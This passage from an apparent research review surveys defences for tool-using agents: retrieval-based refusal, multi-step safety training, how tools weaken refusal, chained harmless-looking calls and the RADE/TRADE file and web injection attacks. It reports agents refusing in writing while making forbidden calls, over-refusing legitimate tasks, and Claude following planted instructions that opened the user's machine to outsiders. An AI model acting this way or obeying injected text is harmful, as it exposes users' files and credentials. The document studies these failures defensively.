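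Halloran attributes the small share to the data, in which the better and worse responses are often similar. The calculation also compares only the size of the two shifts, so it would miss dispreferred examples that moved the probabilities by the same amount in a different direction. The share for FBAs could be much larger, since attacks and legitimate requests are less similar, but Halloran did not measure it. The refusal rates are better evidence that the attack examples matter for FBAs. The strongest evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose strict refusal rate was 73.4% with the attack examples and about 2% without them.

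### Would it work on new attacks?

The test attacks are new to the model, but the same pipeline produced both them and the stored attacks. A test attack may therefore closely resemble a stored one, perhaps one based on another flaw in the same program.

The legitimate requests have a different origin, so distance alone might separate the two groups. A simple check would be to refuse any request whose nearest stored example is an attack, without using a language model. If that rule did nearly as well as RAG-Pref, the high refusal rates would be weak evidence of the model's judgement. Removing every attack of one kind, such as credential theft, from the store and testing on that kind would help show how far the method generalises.

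It would also help to know which examples RAG-Pref retrieves. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) studies a related defence that retrieves examples of safe responses from a store that starts with 50,000 harmful prompts. It checks whether the four examples retrieved for a harmful request involve the same type of attack. Halloran reports no such check for RAG-Pref.

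Attackers also change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected ten months of real chatbot conversations and found that attack detectors trained at one point did worse on later attacks. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels reduced the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. RAG-Pref should be easier to keep current, because a developer can add a newly discovered attack to the store in seconds.

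Attacks by someone who knows what the store contains would be a harder test. Halloran's examples are public, and such an attacker could reword a request until it no longer resembled any stored attack. Halloran leaves this test to future work. No published study appears to have tested RAG-Pref against informed attackers or on attacks outside Halloran's dataset.

Retrieval makes some attacks harder to reuse. An and colleagues used an automated search to find text strings that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions. Most of the strings stopped working once the prompt included retrieved documents. Strings tailored to particular documents worked better, but adding them to a question could change which documents the software retrieved. These strings were machine-made, but an attacker can reword an FBA by hand in plain language.

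The retrieval step also uses only the user's request. Halloran's 2025 paper opens with an indirect prompt injection in which a user asked Claude for information on a topic and told it to carry out whatever actions it found. Claude read a web page containing a chili recipe and a planted instruction, then gave an outsider access to the user's machine. RAG-Pref would have searched for examples similar to the user's request before Claude read the planted instruction. To catch that instruction, the software would have to search again each time a tool returned new text, which Halloran did not test.

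## How can an agent learn to refuse partway through a task?

RAG-Pref and Halloran's DPO training both focus on the opening request. But a file agent often learns what a task involves only by working on it. A problem may first appear in the text of a file, or arise from several calls that each look harmless. Several research groups have therefore trained agents on multi-step tasks, and some of their methods teach a model to refuse to finish a task it has started.

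### A problem that appears at the third call

Suppose someone in a small office asks an agent to gather the setup notes for the office computers into one file in the shared folder, so that everyone can find them. The agent calls `search_files` and finds two notes. It reads the first, which explains how to connect a printer, and then the second, which lists the administrator passwords for every computer. Its next call would be `write_file`, which would let everyone in the office read those passwords.

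The same request could come from a user who forgot that the passwords were in the notes, or from a temp at a colleague's unlocked computer who plans to collect the passwords from the shared folder later.

| What the agent does | Forgetful user | Password thief |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the opening request | Gets no help, for no good reason | Gets nothing |
| Stops after the third call | Gets no combined file, but the passwords stay private | Gets nothing |
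| Writes the file, then stops | Exposes the passwords | Gets the passwords |
| Asks before writing | Can leave the passwords out | Can approve the copy |
| Writes the notes without the passwords | Gets a useful file | Gets only printer instructions |

Nothing in the opening request justifies a refusal. The agent can still refuse in time after the third call, because it has only read files so far. The fourth call writes a shared file, and an apology and refusal after that come too late. Even if the agent overwrites the file, someone may already have opened it.

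The last row shows the best outcome for this task. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) call it safe continuation in *Beyond Task Completion*. They reserve refusal for tasks that have a harmful goal or no safe way to finish.

### AgentAlign's multi-step examples

Training an agent on multi-step tasks requires many realistic examples, and people write them slowly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, generated theirs from "behaviour chains", which are short sequences of general actions such as searching the web or managing files. They worked in five steps:

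1. They defined 42 actions and 64 subcategories of harm. A language model proposed chains of one to five actions that could serve each kind of harm, and the researchers kept 240 chains after checking them by hand.
2. They wrote several simulated tools for each action. If every action in a chain of *N* steps has *M* tools, the chain can become *M*ᴺ different tool sequences.
3. A language model wrote harmful requests for some of these sequences, and legitimate requests based on the same chains. It also wrote borderline requests for sensitive but lawful work, such as security testing.
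4. Other model checks removed requests with the wrong label and requests that lacked details an agent would need.
5. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals of the harmful requests. Mistral Large carried out the legitimate ones with the simulated tools, which produced complete trajectories.

Zhang and colleagues used the final dataset for supervised fine-tuning. It has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two public collections of tool-use data. Because the harmful and legitimate requests come from the same chains, a model can't tell them apart by the required actions alone. Halloran's dataset doesn't match harmful and legitimate requests in this way.

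Zhang and colleagues tested three models on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 legitimate counterparts. Task scores measure how much of a task the agent completed, so a low score is good on harmful tasks and bad on legitimate ones.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Harmful-task score | Legitimate-task score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 0% → 2.8% |
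| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

These are large gains in refusal, and two of the models also got better at legitimate work, probably because they practiced using tools. Prompting the untrained Qwen model to reason before each action raised its legitimate-task score to 69.3%, higher than AgentAlign did. But without the legitimate examples, Qwen's score fell to about 35%.

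Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the trained Qwen model's refusal rate to 97.2%, but the model then also refused 29% of the legitimate tasks. The same instruction raised Ministral's refusal rate before training only from 0% to 0.6%.

AgentAlign's weakness is that it trains a model to decide at the start of a task whether to execute or refuse, based on the request and the available tools. Its harmful examples pair a request with a refusal, while its legitimate examples show the work being done. The model therefore gets little practice in abandoning a reasonable request after reading an alarming file. AgentHarm's harmful tasks are also openly malicious, so refusal rates on them provide little evidence about how a model handles FBAs.

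### MOSAIC's refusal tool

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a training method that gives the model a chance to refuse at every step. On each turn, the model first writes a plan. It can then write a safety check, which considers possible harm, changes to permissions, irreversible effects and any risk that the latest tool result has revealed. Finally, it calls a tool, gives its answer or refuses.

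The model refuses by calling a refusal tool and giving a reason, which ends the task. In the office example, the model could plan the `write_file` call, notice the passwords during its safety check and call the refusal tool instead. It could also revise the plan or ask the user what to do.

A refusal tool has a practical advantage over a written refusal, because the surrounding software can recognise the call and stop the run at once. The refusal also replaces the harmful call, so the two can't occur in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a refusal and a harmful call sometimes did appear in the same turn.

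The safety check is optional, and no separate rule decides when to use it. The model learns this from the rewards its trajectories earn.

### Ranking four trajectories

Agarwal and colleagues trained on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in simulated environments. The model attempted each task four times. GPT-4o then compared the trajectories in pairs, with the model's plans and safety checks included, and chose the safer and more appropriate one or declared a tie. A trajectory's reward is the sum of its results against the others:

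*R*(τᵢ) = Σ *P*(τᵢ, τⱼ), for all *j* ≠ *i*.

*P* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In one published example, a user asks an agent with tools for listing and reading local files to summarize recent research on sound-wave therapy.

| Trajectory | Comparisons | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses because of medical risk | Beats B and C, loses to D | 2 |
| B: gives a general answer from memory | Ties with C and D, loses to A | 1 |
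| C: lists sound frequencies from memory | Ties with B, loses to A and D | 0.5 |
| D: finds a research file, reads it and summarises it | Beats A and C, ties with B | 2.5 |

Training uses GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, here 1.5. D is one point above average and A is half a point above, so the update makes both more likely and makes B and C less likely. The full reward also adds as many as two points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens.

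The example also shows a flaw in the judging. The request is legitimate, and under the judge's instructions an agent should not refuse legitimate tasks, yet the refusal ranked second and training would reinforce it. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the judge preferred a refusal to an unverified answer. The judgments are also somewhat inconsistent, since D beat A and A beat B, but D only tied with B. In one training run, the judge chose the trajectory presented first in about 60% of comparisons. Random ordering keeps this bias from systematically favouring any one trajectory, but the bias still adds noise.

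Comparing pairs of trajectories should help an agent learn when to stop. A judge that labels each trajectory only as appropriate or inappropriate may give the same label to an agent that exposes one password and stops as to one that exposes them all. A judge that compares the two directly can favour the agent that stopped earlier. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with pairs, it refused 87% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, compared with 79% when they used single labels. False refusals were also higher with pairs, at 15% compared with 10%, so some of the difference is general caution.

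Under the judge's instructions, the agent should refuse openly harmful requests straight away and should not refuse legitimate ones. The instructions give no specific guidance on a legitimate request that becomes dangerous at the third tool call.

### MOSAIC's results by model

Agarwal and colleagues tested three open models on AgentHarm and on Agent Security Bench, which adds direct or indirect prompt injections to ordinary tasks. In the table, the first three columns of results come from AgentHarm and the rest from Agent Security Bench. The harm score runs from 0 to 1.

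| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Harm score | False refusals | Direct injections that succeeded | Indirect injections that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

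Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, refused far too much before training. Training cut its false refusals from 43% to 19% and raised its completion rate, but the model also did more harm and followed more injected instructions. It still got better at distinguishing AgentHarm's harmful tasks from its legitimate ones, as the gap between its refusal rates on the two grew from 51 points to 69. But an indirect injection success rate of 39% is hard to accept for an agent with access to someone's files.

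Qwen2.5-7B improved on nearly every safety measure, but its task completion fell by six points. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 73 points to 66. Its main gain was in finishing legitimate tasks. The safety check can't explain that gain because the trained model used the check on only 0.1% of turns. The model did write shorter reasoning, and its average turn on legitimate AgentHarm tasks fell from 1,172 tokens to 262.

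The prompt and the refusal tool may matter as much as the training. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 74% of harmful AgentHarm tasks in Agarwal and colleagues' test but only 21.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Agarwal and colleagues' untrained models already wrote safety checks, which suggests that they had MOSAIC's instructions from the start. With no training, the same instructions and tool cut GPT-4o's harm score from 0.31 to 0.07 but raised its false refusals from 0% to 19%.

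Indirect injection is the best test of whether an agent can stop partway, because the attack first appears in a tool result. The evidence that the safety check helps is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B without the check, and indirect injections succeeded 24% of the time against it, compared with 33% against the version with the check. Direct injections succeeded 49% of the time without the check and 42% with it, so the paper's statement that attack success rose without the check is true only of direct injections.

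The version without the check refused in 28% of the indirect attacks and neither refused nor obeyed the attacker in another 48%. Some of those 48% presumably ignored the planted instruction and carried on with the user's task, which is what the user would want. With the check, only 6% of runs neither refused nor obeyed, and every use of the refusal tool also ended the user's task.

The office example is also a privacy problem. Agarwal and colleagues tested for this with PrivacyLens, a benchmark that measures whether agents leak sensitive information while they work. After training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked information in 26% of tasks, down from 32%, and Phi-4 did so in 32%, down from 38%.

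### Executing, refusing or verifying

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to execute benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before carrying out sensitive ones, such as deleting a directory. If a tool returns planted instructions, the agent should warn the user and wait for an answer.

For a sensitive request, the training software plays the user and answers yes or no at random. The reward is

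*R* = *G* · **1**[*C* = 1 and *A* = *y*].

*G* is 1 if the response has the correct format. *C* is 1 if the agent asked for confirmation, *A* is 1 if it then acted, and *y* is 1 if the simulated user said yes. The bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An agent earns the reward only by asking and then following the simulated user's answer.

Random answers teach the agent to obey the user's decision, but not to judge whether the decision makes sense.

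Sha and colleagues trained one version of each model on user requests alone and another on both requests and tool results. The table shows the share of malicious requests that each version handled correctly in the researchers' own test. It also shows each version's attack score (lower is better) on InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions planted in tool results, and its accuracy on two parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests ordinary tool calls.

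| Model | Training | Malicious requests | InjecAgent | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 0.9 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B | Requests | 99.2 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B | Requests and tool results | 99.9 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B | None | 5.6 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| 14B | Requests | 97.3 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
| 14B | Requests and tool results | 99.2 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

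The 14B model's results are a strong reason not to train only on opening requests. After that training, the model handled almost every malicious request in the researchers' test, but its InjecAgent attack score rose from 12.4 to 51.4. Adding tool results to the training brought the score down to 3.0. The 7B model did not show the same pattern, so the size of the effect may depend on the model.

Training on both made the 14B model much worse at some legitimate work. It lost 28 points on BFCL and nearly 33 on BFCL-Live, although Sha and colleagues write that general performance did not drop significantly. On their own test of useful work, it improved from 75.0 to 94.6, which suggests that it learned the training format better than tool use in general.

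### Repairing the agent's own failures

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FATE, a method that trains agents to ignore planted instructions and still finish the user's task. It does this by having the model correct its own failed trajectories.

The model attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks score each trajectory for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal and valid tool use. For every failure, the model receives its trajectory and scores and proposes eight repairs. The software resets the environment, runs each repair and scores it again. It discards repairs that fall below minimum scores for usefulness, needless refusal or valid tool use. It also discards any repair that scores no better than another on every check and worse on at least one. The model trains on the best remaining repairs,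 first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The whole process runs twice.

In one published example, a user asks the agent to find a flight's arrival time in an email and add it to a travel note. The email ends with an instruction to send the note to an outside address. The untrained model prepares to send the note and never updates it. In the selected repair, the agent copies the arrival time, updates the note and sends nothing.

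Yin and colleagues tested five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in tasks such as email and banking. After training, the attacks' success rate fell from 70–81% of runs to 47–54%, and the share of runs that completed the user's task rose from 13–20% to 39–46%. This is progress on continuing tasks safely, but the attacks still worked about half the time.

The results were much better on openly harmful AgentHarm tasks, where Qwen3-8B's compliance rate fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. On legitimate tasks with no attack, its success rate rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, and its broad refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%.

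Scoring usefulness separately helped the model complete more tasks. When Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B's repairs by security alone, the model completed only 28.6% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 39.2% for full FATE, while planted instructions succeeded at almost the same rate. The method needs reliable automatic checks. A benchmark can test whether an agent sent a forbidden email, but in a real office, automatically checking whether the owner wanted a file shared is much harder.

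### Scoring the moment of refusal

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on the office problem. Its harmful tasks normally require the agent to refuse without calling any tools. But if the danger appears only after a call, the agent should stop as soon as it can recognise the risk. GPT-5.1 writes a checklist for each task, and when the danger appears only after a call, the checklist must cover whether the agent then refuses or keeps calling tools.

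The checklist covers tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Each part gets a score *r* from −1 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average

*R* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

For harmful tasks, tool choice has a weight of 3 and the final response 2.5. If the checklist uses only these two parts, an agent that refuses in time scores 1 on both, for a reward of 1. An agent that makes a forbidden call and then refuses properly scores −1 for tool choice and 1 for the response, for a reward of −0.5/5.5, or about −0.09. An agent that makes the call and never refuses gets −1, so a late refusal earns more than none but much less than a timely one.

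Loye and colleagues averaged the failure rates from four safety benchmarks into one risk score and used BFCL to measure ordinary tool use.

| Model | Average risk | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 15.9% | 83.7% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% → 24.8% | 85.3% → 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% → 28.2% | 68.4% → 71.0% |

Some results were weaker than the averages. Direct injections still succeeded against Qwen3-14B 78% of the time, down from 99%, and GLM-4.7-Flash did not improve against them. None of the four benchmarks isolates tasks in which the danger appears late, so it is unclear how much the special rule for those tasks contributed.

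Loye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a version of Sha and colleagues' reward rules that left out the step that asks for confirmation. The resulting model had an average risk of 24.2%, compared with 15.9% for RUBAS, and a slightly higher BFCL score. DPO on pairs chosen with the RUBAS scores did worse on both measures, with an average risk of 37.6% and a BFCL score of 60.7%. A detailed reward therefore seems to help, and so does scoring the model's new attempts throughout training.

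In one less convincing published example, a user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps to free up space. Models trained with three of the other methods deleted a camera app and a banking app, while the RUBAS model asked the user which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues say the RUBAS model detected the risk of data loss, but its written reasoning doesn't mention that risk. Its stated reason for asking is that no tool can show how much space each app uses, which is false. Asking was the safer choice, but this example is poor evidence that the model detected the risk.

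### Real and simulated file tools

None of these groups tested an agent with the MCP Filesystem server or with live tools on a user's files. Zhang and colleagues wrote Python functions that imitate real services. Agarwal and colleagues, Sha and colleagues, and Loye and colleagues also trained their agents in simulated environments. Yin and colleagues used AgentDojo, which executes the agent's calls and tracks their effects on simulated email accounts and banks. Some of the simulated tools, such as those in the sound-therapy example, do handle files.

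Simulation makes sense for training because an agent has to make harmful calls before it can learn to avoid them. But simulated tasks tend to be short and tidy. Loye and colleagues limited each training conversation to four turns, and they say their method still needs testing with live tools and real human instructions. A real configuration file may run to hundreds of lines, with a single dangerous setting near the end.

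Kang and colleagues trained an agent, SCOPE, in a more realistic environment, where it operates desktop applications through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its training included ordinary tasks, tasks it should refuse, and tasks with an avoidable hazard, such as malicious instructions in a document. Software checks the environment after every step of the hazard tasks, because an agent could cause harm and then restore the files before the task ends.

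After supervised training, SCOPE completed 49.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and avoided the harmful outcome in 66.3% of the tasks in OS-BLIND, where harmless-sounding instructions can lead to harm. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the first figure to 54.2% but lowered the second to 64.3%. The refusal examples accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding harm, while the hazard examples helped the agent keep doing useful work. These results may not carry over to file tools, because clicking through desktop applications takes different skills from choosing the path and text for an `edit_file` call.

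## Which tool sets make refusal harder?

The tools in a session determine how much harm an agent can do, and they can also change how often the model refuses a given request. Models refuse somewhat less often with tools than without them. There is much less evidence that one kind of tool weakens refusal more than another, because most studies that vary the tools also vary the requests.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

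A model can write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call. The surrounding software executes the call regardless of the text, so the harmful action can occur even when the chat window shows a refusal.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models by giving each a handful of simulated tools from one of six fields, including finance, law and the running of computer systems, and asking for data it should not retrieve. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safety training. They checked every tool call against fixed rules. The table shows the share of runs without a forbidden call under three versions of the developer's instructions.

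| Model | Neutral instructions | With a safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude leads mostly because it often doesn't use tools. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar cause, since it made fewer calls when the instructions encouraged more.

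The safety reminder helped every model, but in 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs that included it, the model refused in writing and still made a forbidden call. The problem was worst when GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use tools. In that condition, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call.

The value of a late refusal depends on the tool. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text of the final answer, after all the tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it revealed none of the personal data they had planted. In some of these runs, the model presumably looked up the records and then declined to share them. Such a refusal still keeps the data from the user, but a refusal after `edit_file` has run is too late to prevent the edit.

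According to a rough keyword classifier, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the risk before it went ahead in 222 of its 254 failures. In one run, Claude decided to let the tools' own access controls settle whether the user had permission. That would be unwise with the Filesystem server, which can't check what an edit is for.

Small open models can also refuse a harmful request in writing while still making the tool call, even without a jailbreak. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal, with rates ranging from zero in Mistral-7B to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The only tool fetched web pages, so these calls changed nothing on anyone's computer.

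Mistral-7B's zero is not a good sign either, because the model often answered harmful requests from memory instead of calling the tool. It called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful responses to 67.2% of them overall.

The same study replaced parts of each harmful request with neutral wording. Rewording the action raised the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for rewording the topic. This is consistent with models' tendency to comply with neutrally worded FBAs.

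### The same request with and without tools

All of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs included tools, so they can't show whether the tools themselves weaken refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares matched requests with and without tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, tools, and tools with added pressure to comply. There are 384 distinct harmful requests.

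Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

*D* = (number refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (number refused in chat).

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so *D* is 52%. Dividing by the number of chat refusals keeps the score from depending mainly on how often a model refuses in general.

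| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat (*D*) | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates and helps interpret *D*. A refusal in chat predicts safer behaviour with tools, but how well depends on the model. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat, while for Qwen the refusal made little difference.

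The added pressure raised *D* to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. A safety reminder lowered *D* for every model compared with neutral instructions, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Conditioned divergence (*D*) counts the refusals that disappear when a model gets tools, but not the requests that it answers in chat and doesn't act on when it has tools. Gemma failed to refuse 37% of the harmful requests in chat, yet made unsafe calls on only 17% with tools. A positive *D* therefore doesn't prove that tools made a model more harmful overall. A model that makes no call hasn't necessarily refused, though, since it may give a harmful answer in words. Command R7B called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low score has little to do with judgement.

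The matched requests also differ in wording, since the tool versions ask for particular tools and the chat versions don't mention any. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* tested eleven models on harmful questions about images, with and without four tools: zooming, text recognition, image tagging and a code interpreter. Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools, by an average of 5.7 points. For five commercial models, the researchers also varied the tools and the prompt format independently to separate their effects.

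| Instructions | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Structured | 22.1% | 26.3% |

The tools added about four points in both rows, while the format changed the results by at most half a point. This is the best-controlled evidence that tools weaken refusal. The effect is much smaller than one might expect from the conditioned divergences of 10% to 52%, partly because it is a net change. The evidence covers harmful text answers, such as how to pick someone's pocket, not harmful tool calls.

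What the tools returned made little difference to the failure rate. In another test, the models had only the zoom tool, and a fake version that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as the real one, about 34%. Using a tool at all seems to have been enough to produce that rate.

### Why restoring the refusal signal helps only partly

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this list, *x*, just before the model began its response, and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless chat requests. The difference between the two averages, μₕ and μ₀, gives a direction:

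*r* = (μₕ − μ₀) / ‖μₕ − μ₀‖.

The refusal signal for a request, *a* = *x* · *r*, measures how far the model's internal state lies towards the harmful side.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when a harmful request came with tools. In all five, the signal also tended to be weaker in runs with an unsafe call. A random run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a random run without one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

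If the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers therefore reset the signal for each tool request to its value in the matching chat request, *a*₀:

*x*′ = *x* + (*a*₀ − *a*)*r*.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made no call | Model made a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |
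| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |

Only Gemma improved greatly, and it had made only about 39 unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped using tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe, so the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

Resetting the signal may have had a limited effect because it changes only one number at one layer, and refusal may also depend on other directions or layers. In Llama, the signal hardly weakened with tools, so there was little to restore. Removing the direction during chat raised Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 94%, so the direction does not act as a simple switch for refusal. Llama's result needs particular caution because 61% of its runs in this test began with an unsafe call, compared with 29% in the main experiment.

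Strengthening the signal further stopped more unsafe calls but also interfered with legitimate work. At the highest setting that still gave coherent output, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, while its tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a similar intervention reduced harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B, so a developer couldn't safely apply the same adjustment to every model.

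### More tool calls in a session

In the multimodal study, the model failed to refuse more often as it made more tool calls, even on requests it had refused without tools. When it had tools but didn't use them, it almost never failed to refuse these requests.

This trend is weaker evidence than the comparison with and without tools, because the researchers did not assign the number of calls. A model that refuses immediately makes no calls, and one that is already complying may make several. The calls could therefore be a result of compliance as well as a cause of it.

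The researchers suggest that tool results dilute the original request, because as a session grows, the harmful part makes up less of the text the model is working from and sits further back in it. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by an average of 7.6%. This result supports their explanation better than the trend does, because the researchers controlled when the request was repeated.

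Tool use also changed how models refused. With tools, 52% of refusals began by describing the image, compared with about 19% without them. The researchers take this as a sign that tool results draw a model's attention away from safety.

A file agent may search a folder and read several long files before it makes an edit, so dilution could be a larger problem for it than for an agent with a few image tools. But repeating the request would probably help less with an FBA, because the request has no alarming words to bring back to the model's attention, and the evidence of harm may be in the file it has just read.

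### Chains of harmless-looking calls

A user can also spread a harmful task over several requests, each of which leads to a harmless-looking tool call. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a series of ordinary housekeeping jobs ends with the loss of the only copy of an important document. The harm appears only at the last step, which by then also looks routine.

Li and colleagues built 483 such attacks in simulated settings, including banking, travel and office work, and tested them on eight models. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and the models explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

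For 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried a single request with the same final goal and no earlier steps. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The earlier steps seem to add about 22 percentage points, although the full chain also gave the attacker up to three tries at the last step. The agents never had the chance to refuse the earlier steps, because the researchers wrote them into the conversation history as if the agents had already cooperated.

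Attacks succeeded much less often with live MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker could see the tool descriptions but not the contents of the system. Prepared chains succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for attacks that a model improvised from the goal alone. This setting is the closest to a real file agent, but it had only 32 tasks, so the difference is about seven successes.

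*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared chains with attempts to persuade an agent to carry out an entire harmful task. The table shows how often each approach succeeded.

| Model | Persuasion | Chain of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% |

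Chains worked better than persuasion on every model, and the gap was largest for the models that resisted persuasion best. Some of the gap may come from the extra turns, since attackers had up to 20 turns for a chain and only seven for persuasion. Successful chains against Qwen-3 took 8.5 turns on average.

Reminders gave limited protection. A general safety reminder cut successful persuasion of Claude to 6.9%, but chains still succeeded 57.9% of the time. In Li and colleagues' tests, an instruction to weigh harms and benefits before each call reduced success on GPT-4.1's first try from 87.4% to 58.6%, but success returned to 86.7% by the third try.

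Training a model to refuse mid-task might help with chains of tool calls, but only if the model considers the calls' combined effect. If it judges each call separately, it may find nothing to refuse.

### Combined servers

When an agent has servers besides the Filesystem server, text written by a stranger can influence what the agent does to the user's files, and secrets from those files can leave the machine.

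Radosevich and Halloran use the name Retrieval-Agent Deception (RADE) for the poisoned-document attack that led to the Slack theft. It works only if the victim downloads the attacker's file. Halloran broadened this into Total Retrieval-Agent Deception (TRADE), in which the attacker only has to post a web page. The victim asks the agent to add the page to a searchable database, and so doesn't need to download a suspicious file by hand.

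The table shows how the servers worked together in the demonstrations, all of which used Claude.

| Attack | How the planted text reached Claude | Servers that did the damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADE | Downloaded file, document search | One that could read program settings, and Slack | Access keys appeared in a company-wide channel |
| RADE | Downloaded file, document search | Filesystem | An outsider could log in to the machine |
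| TRADE | Web browser, document search | Filesystem | An outsider gained immediate access |
| TRADE | Web browser, document search | Filesystem | An outsider gained access whenever the machine restarted or the user opened a terminal |

In the last case, Claude recognised that the instructions were malicious and followed them anyway. The demonstrations show that additional servers gave Claude more ways to cause harm and gave outsiders a way to reach it, but not that the servers made Claude less willing to refuse. To test that, the researchers would have had to plant the same instructions while varying the number of unrelated servers.

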